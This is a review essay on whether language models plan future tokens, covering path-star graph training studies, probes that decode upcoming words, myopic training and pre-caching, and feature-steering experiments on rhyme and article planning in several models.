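Their objective is a form of masked diffusion, which generates text by filling in hidden tokens over several passes. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* also found that such models could reach high accuracy on graphs with five arms and five nodes per path. But some training runs succeeded while others never improved, so the objective makes a solution easier to find, but training still doesn't find it reliably.

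*Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) kept next-token prediction but changed the training text. In half of the training examples, its method, Trelawney, inserts a note containing some of the later nodes right after the start node. Special tokens mark the beginning and end of the note. The worked example becomes "4, note: 2, 8, 2, 7". When the network predicts the note, it can't find 2 by looking up the node before it on the path, 8, because 8 isn't in the text yet, so it has to work back from 7. Once 2 is in the text, finding 8 takes one more backward lookup.

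The researchers trained the networks on 200,000 examples, then tested them with and without a note. A network that first writes its own note can read part of its plan back from the text, which is useful but isn't internal planning. To choose the right arm without a note, the network has to work out the answer internally.

The language model Llama-3.2-1B could do this on graphs with up to 20 arms and five nodes per path. On two-arm graphs with ten nodes per path, it scored 91% when it wrote a note and 50% when it didn't. The larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 100% on the same graphs without a note.

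*Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji, 2026) uses token-order prediction, which adds an output layer that ranks upcoming tokens by how soon they will appear. If the method looks W positions ahead, a token that next appears d positions away gets a target score of W − d. For example, if W is 4 and the network still has to write nodes 8, 2 and 7, in that order, their scores are 3, 2 and 1. The training loss converts these scores to shares of about 67%, 24% and 9%, if we ignore any tokens after the path.

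Training therefore encourages the network to represent the whole arm before it writes 8. Zuhri and colleagues add this objective to next-token prediction and remove the extra output layer after training. They report that networks trained this way find paths on graphs where next-token prediction and two versions of multi-token prediction fail. Multi-token prediction requires the network to predict the exact token at each of several future positions, and they suggest that predicting the approximate order is easier to learn. Frydenlund had independently tried a similar ranking loss, which worked better than predicting the arm's nodes as an unordered set.

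Another proposal, next-latent prediction (Teoh and colleagues, 2025), trains a transformer to predict latent states (internal representations) as well as tokens. Xu and colleagues place it among methods that build in prior knowledge of the computation the network should learn. Success with such a method shows that a network can use the solution, but gives little evidence about whether ordinary training would have found it.

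The table gives some of the reported results. They cannot be used to rank the methods, because the papers differ in their networks, amounts of training and tests. Entries marked "runs" show how many training runs learned the task, and other percentages are accuracies on whole paths.

| Source and network | Change | Graph | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frydenlund, large encoder-only | Same graph, different goals | 5 arms, 5 nodes per path | 2 of 11 runs | 11 of 11 runs |
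| Frydenlund, six-layer decoder-only | Same graph, different goals | 5 arms, 5 nodes per path | 0 of 11 runs | 0 of 11 runs |
| Kitouni and colleagues, GPT-based | Random masking | 2 arms | 50% | 100% |
| Thankaraj and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B | Inserted notes | 5 arms, 5 nodes per path | 20% | 100% |
| Thankaraj and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B | Inserted notes | 2 arms, 10 nodes per path | 50% | 50%, or 91% after writing a note |
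| Thankaraj and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | Inserted notes | 5 arms, 5 nodes per path | 100% | 100% |
| Thankaraj and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | Inserted notes | 20 arms, 5 nodes per path | 5% | 100% |
| Thankaraj and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | Inserted notes | 2 arms, 10 nodes per path | 50% | 100% |

The most surprising result is that Llama-3.2-3B reached 100% on five-arm graphs with ordinary next-token training. GPT-2 Large had failed on the same kind of graph. The original failure therefore does not extend to every pretrained language model, even with the same training data and objective.

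This result comes from only one Llama model, though, and Thankaraj and colleagues report the best result from three learning rates. Xu and colleagues found that a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, could not learn paths of the same length, but they trained it to predict only the first node after the start, while Llama was also trained on the rest of the path. Perhaps a capable pretrained model learns something useful from the later nodes before it starts relying on the shortcut. Nobody has tested this by training the same model both ways.

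### Longer paths and more general graphs

Saparov and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers on graphs of more general shapes, with both short and long searches in the training data. According to Xu and colleagues, these networks could find, with almost perfect accuracy, paths that required at least 15 internal steps.

Frydenlund thinks this variety explains why decoder-only transformers succeeded there and failed on path-star graphs. Saparov and colleagues did not train decoder-only networks on path-star graphs, so the two sets of results are compatible. They also found that the mix of graph shapes was critical and that learning became harder as the graphs grew. Letting the networks write out a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another, did not solve this difficulty.

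Xu and colleagues distinguish between discovering a method and carrying it out. Language models they trained only on graphs with depths of six, seven or eight nodes beyond the start never did better than guessing. But some models they trained at a single depth of five or less did better than chance at depths of up to eight. These models could partly carry out a trace that they could not have discovered from the longer examples alone.

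Their mistakes also suggest that they worked backward from the goal. When Qwen2.5-7B failed on graphs deeper than those it had trained on, 95% of its errors were nodes on the correct arm but at the wrong distance from the start. In the worked example, such an error would be answering 2 instead of 8, as if the network had started at 7 and stopped one step too soon.

Xu and colleagues extended the range further by teaching the method directly. They trained a small transformer to write out its backward trace, then gradually removed the written steps from the training examples. The transformer eventually solved two-arm graphs with six nodes beyond the start without writing out any steps. Without this training, the same kind of network had not got past three nodes, even with more layers or attention heads.

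Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, can do far more. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on block-stacking problems that have the same structure as path-star graphs. The table is the start node, and each tower is an arm. The prompt lists in random order which block rests on which. The model has to find the goal blocks, clear whatever is on top of them and stack them in a new tower.

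Gemini produced optimal plans for some problems with more than 100 goal blocks. When Bohnet and colleagues disguised the problems as abstract graphs, the model began to fail occasionally at around 90 goal blocks and failed consistently above 150. About 58% of its plans in this set of problems were valid and only 21% were optimal, although they describe the plans as tracking the theoretical optimum almost perfectly.

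This still goes well beyond the path-star experiments, but Gemini could write thousands of words of reasoning along the way. The result shows that a language model can solve problems with this structure, but not that it can plan a solution internally before it starts to write.

### Graphs stored in the weights

In all these experiments, each prompt contains a graph with new labels. Noroozizadeh and colleagues instead trained networks to memorise one fixed graph. These networks succeeded, apparently because their internal representations reflected distances in the graph. A network with such representations only has to check which neighbour of the start is closest to the goal, however long the arm is.

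The shortcut is still available with a memorised graph, because each node after the start has only one successor. So a network can learn the shortcut and still learn to choose the right arm, if there is an easier way to make that choice. As the title of their paper says, it is unclear why training produces such a geometry.

Words in ordinary text keep roughly the same meanings and associations from one text to the next, so they are more like the nodes of a fixed graph than like freshly assigned numbers. Frydenlund suspects that meaningful labels would make path-star graphs much easier too. A language model might therefore choose a word that suits a later one because the two are closely associated, without working through the words between them.

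### What remains of the original claim

Decoder-only transformers can express a solution to the path-star task, and they learn it on small graphs when trained differently, so the architecture is not the basic obstacle. The task is still harder for them than for encoder-only transformers, which can read the edges in either direction.

The failure depends on combining next-token prediction with examples that all require an equally long trace and whose labels change meaning from one example to the next. Next-token prediction isn't sufficient to cause the failure, since it works when the training data include nearer goals or shorter paths, and it worked for Llama-3.2-3B on small graphs with the original kind of data. Bachmann and Nagarajan fixed the size of the graphs, which removed the variety that might have let the networks learn.

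The results still support a narrower claim, that networks often fail to find a long internal computation when training rewards only the finished result. The remedies in Frydenlund's experiments stopped working as graphs grew. Frydenlund considers the path-star task a poor test of new planning methods because a method may succeed only by making this particular puzzle easier to learn.

The remedies have had mixed results on ordinary text. Thankaraj and colleagues trained models on children's stories with notes about later sentences. When these models wrote without notes, a GPT-4 judge preferred their stories to those from ordinary next-token training only 40% of the time. Zuhri and colleagues found that token-order prediction improved a seven-billion-parameter model on seven of nine general language benchmarks, mostly by less than two percentage points, but these benchmarks do not measure planning.

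The results give little reason to expect that next-token training prevents language models from planning. Text contains dependencies of many lengths, from the choice of "an" before "accountant" to a rhyme at the end of a line, so a model can learn from shorter problems before longer ones. Only experiments on language models can show whether they learn to plan from these problems.

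## Future words that can be decoded from present activations

The path-star experiments leave open whether language models prepare for later words when they write ordinary text. Several groups have looked for such preparation by training probes to predict upcoming words, or properties of a whole reply, from the model's earlier activations. The probes often succeed, but few of these studies tested whether the model uses the information the probes decode.

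### The next few words

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, tested how much a single activation vector reveals about the next four tokens. They used GPT-J, which has six billion parameters and 28 layers. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J continues with "New York City". The researchers took the vector at "in" from one layer and tried to recover "New", "York" and "City" from it.

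The simplest method was a linear probe trained on 100,000 tokens. The best method copied the activation vector into a second run of GPT-J, at the last of ten artificial prompt tokens optimised to make GPT-J repeat its predictions from the original text. On 1,000 test tokens, this method predicted the token after next with more than 48% accuracy at some layers, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that used only the frequencies of token pairs. For names that span several tokens, accuracy was 44%, 42% and 37% at one, two and three tokens beyond the next. The middle layers gave the best results for these later tokens, while the last layer was best for the next token.

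The test was easier than these figures suggest. Pal and colleagues sampled only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. They also supplied the correct tokens in between, so GPT-J already had "New" in the second run when it had to predict "York". A fairer baseline would have been GPT-J with the same artificial prompt and intermediate tokens, but without the copied vector.

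Accuracy was also much higher on predictable text, at 95% where GPT-J's confidence in its next token was above 90% and 26% where it was below 30%. When a model assigns high probability to "New" after "Madison Square Garden is located in", it is completing a familiar phrase, and "York" is predictable from that phrase whether or not the model has prepared it.

Copying a vector into another run is an intervention, but optimising the prompt to extract information from the vector makes the method more like training a probe. When Pal and colleagues used ordinary prompts, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", the vector from layer 14 produced the correct token after next in at most 22% of cases for any type of token, compared with up to 52% with the optimised prompt. The vector contains some information about later words but does not reliably make GPT-J write them in a new context.

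### Properties of a whole reply

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, made a more ambitious claim, that a model plans parts of its entire reply as soon as it has read the prompt. They tried to predict six properties of a reply:

- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in a solution to a maths problem
- the animal that appears in a story
- the answer to a multiple-choice question, given after an explanation
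- whether the model's answer to a multiple-choice question is correct
- whether the model's verdict on a factual claim is correct

For each property, the researchers saved the model's activations at the end of the prompt, let it write a reply, and trained a probe with one hidden layer to predict the property from the activations. They tested four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters, and their base models. The probes did better than chance on all six properties, even when trained on one dataset and tested on another. Within a model family, they did better on larger models. When asked to estimate the length of their own answers, the models were much less accurate than the probes.

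The models always chose the most probable next token, so the prompt determined the reply. Every property of the reply could in principle be computed from the prompt, and the probe's success shows only that some of these properties are easy to compute from the activations. Several are easy to predict because a hard question makes a wrong answer more likely and a complicated maths problem takes more steps. A teacher could often make the same predictions about a pupil from the exam paper, without knowing anything about the pupil's plans.

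If the model sampled its words at random instead, one prompt could lead to a fox in one reply and an owl in another. The activations at the end of the prompt would be identical, so they could show at most which animals were likely. Dong and colleagues suggest training probes on averages over several sampled replies, but leave this for future work.

The data also include some easier cases. According to the appendix, the researchers added replies cut off a few tokens before the word that reveals the answer. In one of their examples, a model explains that someone who wants to be around people "would go to a populated area", then chooses the option "populated areas". Activations from just before that choice would reveal it because the explanation already contains the answer. The test data contained such cases too, so the scores may not cleanly measure what the model represents at the end of the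 prompt.

For two of the properties, Dong and colleagues applied their probes at successive points in the reply. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret this as a global plan, followed by a period of local writing, then a clearer plan as the context accumulates. However, the late rise could reflect clues in the text. The drop in the middle isn't evidence against a plan, because later positions can access a plan at the end of the prompt through attention without copying it into their own activations.

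Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established whether these representations influence what the model writes.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two reasons why present activations may help predict later tokens. The first is pre-caching, in which the model computes something now that only later tokens need. The second is what they call breadcrumbs, in which the model computes what it needs for the next token and this happens to be useful later too. For example, a model that represents a text as a bread recipe can use that representation to predict both the next word and the word "oven" ten words later.

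Training on next tokens can encourage pre-caching because later positions read the activations of earlier ones. If the model predicts the tenth token badly, training can adjust the computation at the third position to help the tenth. Let ℓⱼ be the error at position j and θᵢ the weights as the model uses them at position i. The training signal for position i is then

∇ℓᵢ + ∇ℓᵢ₊₁ + ∇ℓᵢ₊₂ + …

where each gradient ∇ shows how changing θᵢ would change that error. The first term improves the current prediction. All the others improve later predictions, and they are what teaches a model to pre-cache.

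Wu and colleagues removed these later terms, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still read everything that earlier positions computed, so it benefits from breadcrumbs, but training never adjusts an earlier position for the sake of a later one. If the myopic model predicts text worse than an ordinary one, the difference is the value of pre-caching. Wu and colleagues call this difference the myopia gap. (Their proof that the procedure leads to a myopic model assumes an error function with a single minimum, which real networks do not have.)

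To show that the method can detect pre-caching, they built a task that requires it. At each position, the model receives a random number x and the result of a biased coin flip. On tails it has to output x. On heads, the correct output is a sum over the previous ten positions:

yₙ = sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

A small two-layer transformer would struggle to compute ten sines in a single layer. But it can compute sin(10x) at each position, even though the result is useless there, and add up the stored values at later positions. The table gives the error for different probabilities of heads, scaled so that a model that always outputs zero scores 1.26.

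| Probability of heads | Chance that no later position needs a given sine | Error, ordinary training | Error, myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.007 | 1.26 |

The ordinary model solved the task even when nine out of ten stored sines would never be needed, while the myopic model did little better than always answering zero. Linear probes also found sin(10x) in the ordinary model after its first layer. This result is more convincing than most probe results because a linear probe can't compute the sine from x on its own, and the model doesn't need the value at that position.

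The gap between the ordinary and myopic models was much smaller on natural language. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 4.6 million short texts. The ordinary model had a prediction loss of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40, where lower is better. A third model, which could not read earlier positions, scored 5.33. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier positions, although training had never adjusted its earlier computations to help later ones.

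A small gap could still occur with a lot of pre-caching if the harm to the current prediction nearly cancelled the later benefit. To check this, the researchers trained another model only to predict the next token, using past activations from the finished ordinary model. It scored 3.26, barely better than the ordinary model's 3.28 (lower is better), so any pre-caching reduces the ordinary model's next-token accuracy very little.

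Wu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters using both ordinary and myopic training, and found that the difference in loss grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards. They conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models do and that pre-caching becomes significant in larger ones. The evidence on size is weaker than the GPT-2 result because all the Pythia models had already gone through ordinary training. The myopic versions may have kept some of the pre-caching they had learned, or may not have had enough further training to adjust to losing it.

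Even the largest of these models is smaller than GPT-J and nearly all the models that Dong and colleagues probed. The texts were also only 64 tokens long, so the experiments could not measure preparation over longer distances.

Pre-caching also differs from planning. A stored sine helps with later outputs without committing the model to any of them. Conversely, a model that represents "accountant" in order to write "an" is using a planned word to predict its next token, so even a myopic model could learn to do this. A small myopia gap therefore doesn't rule out planning one word ahead.

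The gap is more directly relevant to a model that chooses a rhyme at the end of one line for use at the end of the next, since the rhyme hardly helps predict the next token. But the gap is an average over ordinary text, in which couplets are rare, so it would barely change even if a model planned every rhyme it wrote.

### Swapping the animals

In their experiment with children's stories, Hanna and Ameisen tested directly whether the information Dong and colleagues had decoded about the animal influences the output. Their probes predicted the animal about as well as Dong and colleagues' probes on Llama-3 8B, the only model both groups tested. Scores were also close to 0.6 (out of 1) on the Qwen-3 models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, but below 0.5 on the other Qwen-3 models.

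But swapping the last-token activations between prompts rarely produced the other prompt's animal, and in more than 70% of cases the original animal did not change. Some of the changes may have occurred because the swap also forces the model to begin its sentence with the other prompt's first word, which can lead to a different animal.

This is good evidence that the activations at the last token do not determine the animal on their own. It doesn't rule out an early choice, because the swap left the rest of the prompt intact. The model could also have stored its choice at an earlier token, or worked out the animal again from the story's setting. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that if several features carry a plan, an intervention has to change all of them to have a strong effect. Llama-3 8B also responded more than the Qwen models.

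They have a second reason to doubt that the models plan in this task. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage. Many animals are small and curious, so the words before "fox" don't lead to it in particular. Backward planning requires the choice of a goal to shape the steps leading to it. Even if the model had chosen the fox in advance, that choice would not have shaped the earlier words.

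### Predictions that improve as the model writes

*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, 2026) proposes that models can plan whole sequences but appear short-sighted because their plans change as they write. On this account, a model is less certain how to continue a prompt written by a person, because the prompt differs from text the model would produce. It starts with a plan based on general expectations from its training, and the plan shifts and eventually settles as the model's own text accumulates. Early activations would then predict later words poorly, and activations from later in the reply would predict them better.

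Yan and colleagues tested this by asking Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to guess the heights of random British adults, in centimetres, one after another. Each model produced 69 sequences of 60 numbers, with a different starting number for each sequence. They then fitted a linear regression that predicted later numbers from the model's activations. They used R², the share of the variation in the later numbers that the regression accounts for, to measure the strength of planning.

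R² fell sharply with distance, as in earlier studies that found mainly short-range information. But at a fixed distance of eight tokens (the third number after the current comma), R² rose as the sequence grew longer, reaching nearly 0.8 for Llama and almost 1.0 for Qwen.

Yan and colleagues conclude that the models increasingly keep to their plans. A simpler explanation is that the sequences become repetitive. The models again always chose the most probable token, which can easily produce a repeating pattern when the task is to list numbers. Once a model alternates between a few heights, its current state predicts the third number ahead almost perfectly. The sequence 0, 2, 4, 6 is just as predictable and requires no plan. Yan and colleagues asked for independent guesses, but the models may not have produced them.

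A high R² could also partly reflect overfitting, because at each position the regression could use thousands of activation values to fit only 69 sequences. The method penalises complicated fits, but Yan and colleagues calculated R² on the data used for fitting and report no test on new sequences. Overfitting alone would not explain why R² rises along the sequence, since the number of examples stays the same.

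There is also no comparison with text from another source. Longer sequences contain both more numbers and more of the model's own output, and either could make the next numbers easier to predict. Giving the model equally long and regular sequences written by people would help separate these two explanations.

A second experiment compared how each model continued 64 numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution with how it continued 64 numbers it had generated itself. The researchers expected the first new number to be closer to the true average when the model continued its own numbers. For Llama, the difference was significant at five of the seven averages tested, but using its own numbers brought the first new number closer to the average at only three of them and moved it further away at the other two. For Qwen, none of the seven differences was significant. This is weak support for the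 theory, and it concerns bias in the output rather than any representation of later numbers. Yan and colleagues say their results may not extend to free text.

How far ahead one can decode also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured the mutual information between a model's early computation and its later tokens, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In models trained on sequences from an artificial grammar, the early computation was informative mainly about the next few tokens. In models trained on long path-finding problems, it remained fairly informative about later tokens, even with ordinary next-token training. But mutual information is correlational too, and a path-finding problem largely fixes the later tokens in advance.

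### From decoding to evidence of a plan

Successful decoding shows that a model's activations contain information about a later output before the model writes it. This information can help researchers estimate how long a reply will be, flag a likely mistake, or decide where to look for a plan. A failure to decode is modest evidence against a plan at that position, provided that the probe could have read one.

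One easy check would be to train the same probe on a different model's activations as that model reads the same prompts. If this second probe predicted the first model's animals equally well, the information would probably come from the story and not from a choice specific to the first model.

To get evidence of a plan from decoding, researchers have to replace the decoded word's representation with another word's and measure two effects. The later word should change to the replacement more often than it does after a random change of the same size. The words in between should also change so that the new ending fits better than the old one. If neither changes, researchers still need to repeat the test at other positions, and at several together.

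The task also has to allow a choice. Rhyming couplets work well because the first line limits how the second can end without determining the exact word, and the earlier words of the second line can lead up to a particular ending.

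## Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma and Qwen: planned or improvised

Rhyming couplets meet these conditions, and four research groups have used them to test language models. Their conclusions range from no planning in Gemma-2-2B to planning in all 23 models one group tested. The measurements conflict less than the conclusions because the groups looked for different things in different places.

### The rabbit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

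In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku the heading "A rhyming couplet:", the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and a line break. Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

When the researchers used a cross-layer transcoder to trace the features that led to "rabbit", they found that an important group was active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for the words "rabbit" and "habit", and these later raised the score of "rabbit" at the end of the line. The researchers had expected to find improvisation, with features for the rhyme and features for the meaning combining at the end of the line to produce "rabbit".

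The prompt contains the "it" sound but neither "rabbit" nor "habit". A feature for the sound may therefore just describe the first line, while a feature for "rabbit" shows that Haiku has started to pick an ending.

When the team suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme changed too, since "like a starving" would not lead naturally to "habit". The team also suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green", taken from another poem, at one position at a time. This affected the last word only when they did it at the line break. If Haiku had chosen its rhyme at the end of the line, changes near the end should have had some effect, so this is good evidence that in this poem it chose the rhyme early.

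It is harder to know how often Haiku plans its rhymes. In a test on 25 poems, Haiku used a word injected at the line break 70% of the time, but this does not show how often it puts one there itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that their transcoder may have lacked the right features, or that Haiku does not always plan. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to publish successes. They present their cases as existence proofs, and the rabbit example is convincing evidence that Haiku can plan a rhyme.

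### Two criteria for a plan

Nainani and colleagues turned this kind of evidence into a procedure for other models and tasks. They used sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but reconstruct their input activations instead of predicting a block's output. Each feature has an output direction W, the vector it contributes when active. They count a feature as planning if it meets two criteria.

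The first, future-token encoding, concerns what the feature represents. The researchers convert W into a score for every token in the vocabulary, the same way the model converts its final vector. The feature passes if the highest-scoring tokens include one that the model writes later.

To test the second condition, precursor influence, the researchers subtract αW, where α sets the strength, from the residual stream at an early position and let the model continue. The feature meets the condition only if the next token changes, at least one token between it and the future token changes, and the future token disappears from the output. If a feature encodes a future token but affects it only when the model writes it, the researchers call that improvisation.

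Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, so a text of 100 tokens gives some 42 million combinations of feature and position, which would take too long to test. For each token the model writes, the procedure instead finds a smaller set of features, usually 20,000 to 30,000, that recovers at least 60% of the original prediction. It keeps the features that encode a later token and groups those that encode the same token at the same position. It then suppresses each group and, if the group passes this test, works backward to the earliest position where the group matters.

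Gemma ended the carrot couplet with "habit", and no features passed both criteria. The researchers then inspected the roughly 26,000 features behind "habit" by hand. One group responded to sounds such as "et", and another to expressions of compulsion such as "had to grab" and "must". Features that produced "habit" mattered only at the last word. The working hypothesis is that cues from sound and theme combine late to select the word, which is what Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find in Haiku.

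The sound features could not have passed the first criterion, because they do not correspond to any one word. So the null result is evidence that Gemma did not choose "habit" early, but it provides little evidence about whether the need for a rhyme affected the rest of the line.

### The same test on code

Nainani and colleagues also ran the procedure on 60 short Python exercises that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B solves correctly. It labelled 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and was inconclusive for the other 36.

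In one exercise, Gemma has to sort pairs such as ('English', 88) by their second value. It writes `return sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`, where `x[1]` is the mark because Python counts from zero. A feature that points to "1" is already active at the word "sorted". When the researchers suppressed this feature, Gemma wrote a closing bracket instead of the comma after `marks` and never produced the "1". The program then sorted the pairs by subject and failed its test.

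Nainani and colleagues conclude that Gemma writes the comma because it is planning to write "1". But a closing bracket ends the expression, so it rules out every later token there, whether or not Gemma had planned any of them. The feature may also represent the instruction to sort by the second value, without which the expression would not need a sorting key. The criteria can't easily distinguish a plan to write a token from a representation of the task that leads to the same token.

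Another exercise shows why the researchers needed a "can't say" label. Gemma has to form the largest possible number from a list of digits. When it has written `max_` and is about to write `num`, some features already point to the minus sign in `digits[n-i-1]` later in the line. When the researchers suppressed these features, Gemma wrote `digits = len(digits)` followed by a long column of quotation marks. The features technically passed both criteria, because the minus sign disappeared and the tokens before it changed. But the suppression broke the model, which would remove a future token whether or not the model had planned it.

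Nainani and colleagues also compared the instruction-tuned model with its base version. The base model solved all 11 improvisation exercises but only seven of the 13 planning ones. In one failure, it had features pointing to the "2" in the correct formula and others pointing to a minus sign in a wrong one. Suppressing the minus-sign features led it to write the correct formula. The researchers infer that instruction tuning refines plans that the base model already has. The example fits this, but the base model may have failed more planning exercises simply because they were harder.

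### One word ahead in Qwen-3

Choosing between "a" and "an" requires less foresight than rhyming and is easier to score. Hanna and Ameisen (Ameisen also worked on the Haiku study) assembled 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which require "an". They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. All of them usually got "a" right. The two smallest wrote "a" every time, and only the largest (14B) chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

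The researchers counted a feature as planning-related if it was active at the last word of the prompt and connected with the coming noun, such as "accountant". As in the accountant example, switching these features off made the models worse at choosing "an". Where a model had failed, multiplying the features by five made it much better at this, but boosting randomly chosen features did not help. Neither change to the planning features had much effect on the "a" examples, perhaps because "a" is the default and requires no preparation.

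Boosting also worked in the 4B and 8B models, which often chose the wrong article. Far fewer planning features were active when these models failed than when they succeeded, so they seem to have a version of the same mechanism that doesn't always switch on.

A simpler explanation is that the vector for "accountant" happens to resemble the one for "an" and directly raises the score of "an". To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features while holding all other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, so most of the effect passes through intermediate features that favour one article or the other. Alternatively, a model may treat "an accountant" as a single unit, in which case it would be continuing one long word rather than planning the next word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where they found similar features.

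The mechanism is not general, even for small grammatical choices. Qwen-3 models had few planning features for the Spanish articles "el" and "la", and interventions had little effect. Results were better in Chinese, where a noun after a number takes a measure word, similar to "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Swapping the planned noun changed the measure word as expected in up to 52.2% of cases, though this test used only ten sentences.

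### Looking up the rhyme near the end

A model can rhyme a second line with the first without storing a rhyme in advance, because the first line stays in the text and the model can attend to it at any later word. It could write most of the second line without regard to the rhyme, then look up the sound just before the line ends. Hanna and Ameisen found that the larger Qwen-3 models do roughly this.

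The researchers had Qwen-3 32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics, because models might have memorised existing poems. The 14B model completed about 60% of the couplets with an exact rhyme, and about 80% if a shared vowel sound counted as a rhyme, as in "craze" and "page". For each model, they took up to 100 successful couplets and traced the features that led to the rhyming word.

In one of them, the first line is "Fury burns where calm once stayed" and the 14B model adds "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The process has five steps:

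1. The model begins the second line with little sign of planning.
2. Partway through, features that respond near the end of a line of poetry become active.
3. These features make the model attend to the end of the first line, where other features mark the line's end.
4. Attention copies the sound of "stayed" into the second line, as separate features for the vowel and the final consonant.
5. The sound features raise the scores of rhyming words until the model writes "laid".

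Interventions support these steps. When the researchers boosted the near-end features from early in the second line, every model except the smallest rhymed more than two tokens sooner. Some lines then contained several rhymes in a row, such as "Beneath the gray lay stray". On couplets that the larger models had all rhymed correctly before, suppressing the near-end features reduced their success to below 20%. Suppressing the features that mark the end of the first line had a similar effect, though the second lines remained fluent. Redirecting five attention heads away from the end of the first line had a smaller effect, but success still fell far below 100%, so those heads carry part of the information.

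This is a well-tested alternative to an early plan. A model that works this way needs no candidate word at the line break, and its rhyme sound reaches the second line when only a few words are left to adapt. However, the tracing started from the rhyming word, so it could not show whether the sound had affected any earlier words. Hanna and Ameisen tested that separately.

### A new rhyme without a better lead-in

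Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme sound at the end of the first line by multiplying the original sound features by −3 and adding those from another couplet at seven times their normal strength. The 8B and 14B models then switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases at best. This is moderate success, given that the 14B model rhymes correctly only about 60% of the time without interference. The result shows that the sound features at the end of the first line control the later rhyme, so they count it as forward planning.

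Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. In the two largest models, a steered line diverged from the original sooner than two randomly sampled lines diverged from each other. This difference alone does not show that the steered line prepares better for the new ending, so the researchers removed the last word from both the original and the steered line and asked the model to supply it again.

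| Line without its last word | Steering while the model chooses the word | Rhyme counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Towards the new rhyme | New | About the same as for the steered line |
| Steered | Towards the new rhyme | New | About the same as for the original line |
| Original | None | Original | Nearly 100% |
| Steered | None | Original | Nearly 60% |

The model did not reach the new rhyme more often from the steered line than from the original line, which it should have done if the steered line had led up to that rhyme. The researchers had selected couplets in which the model rhymed successfully, so success with the original line was almost guaranteed. The drop from nearly 100% to nearly 60% is therefore weak evidence that the steered line suits the old rhyme less well. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that there is no strong backward planning, but note that the larger models'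 results lean slightly towards it.

The test may not be very sensitive. The search for sound features found only a moderate share of them, so steering may often have failed because it left part of the old sound in place, and a better lead-in would not have helped in those cases. When steering did work, the model had the new sound available whichever line it was completing, which would reduce the benefit of a good lead-in.

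The models also showed signs of planning over a few words. In some couplets, features for a specific word, such as "night", were active before the model wrote a phrase like "in the night". The researchers boosted such features in the middle of simple children's stories. In one case, "She saw a cat and started to follow it" became "She saw a cat in the night". But even in the 14B model, only 10% of outputs contained the target word, made sense and adapted the preceding words to it.

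### Planning in 23 models

Maar and colleagues tested models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen-3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. To avoid needing a transcoder, they steered the models with differences between average activations. They tested ten rhyme families, such as "-ight" and "-ing". For each family, they used 85 first lines to calculate the averages and 20 for testing.

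For each model and pair of rhyme families, they chose the layer and position where steering worked best, with the position being either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. They added the vector at that one token, then had the model write the second line 50 times for each test line. Nearly every model produced the new rhyme about as often as it produced the correct one without steering. The exceptions were the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were already among the worst at rhyming.

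The researchers used a method they call regeneration to test whether the earlier words in a line prepare for its rhyme. In one couplet, Gemma 2 9B followed "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The researchers deleted the first line and the word "trick", then had the model complete "And stood for years, enduring every". The prompt no longer contained "brick", so if the model still chose an "-ick" word more often than chance, the remaining words in the line must favour that ending.

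All 23 models passed this test on their ordinary couplets. The researchers estimated chance from how often the regenerated words belonged to the other rhyme families. They then repeated the test on steered lines. Steering Gemma 2 9B towards "-ain" makes "enduring sun and rain" the favoured ending, and the model completes "enduring sun and" with "rain" even without the first line. Across models, steered lines led to the new rhyme almost as often as ordinary lines led to the original one.

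Maar and colleagues also steered models' answers to questions. Steering a model from "elephant" towards "whale" made it write "a" more often and "an" less often, and such shifts appeared in all 23 models. The team therefore describes implicit planning as universal, though weaker in small models.

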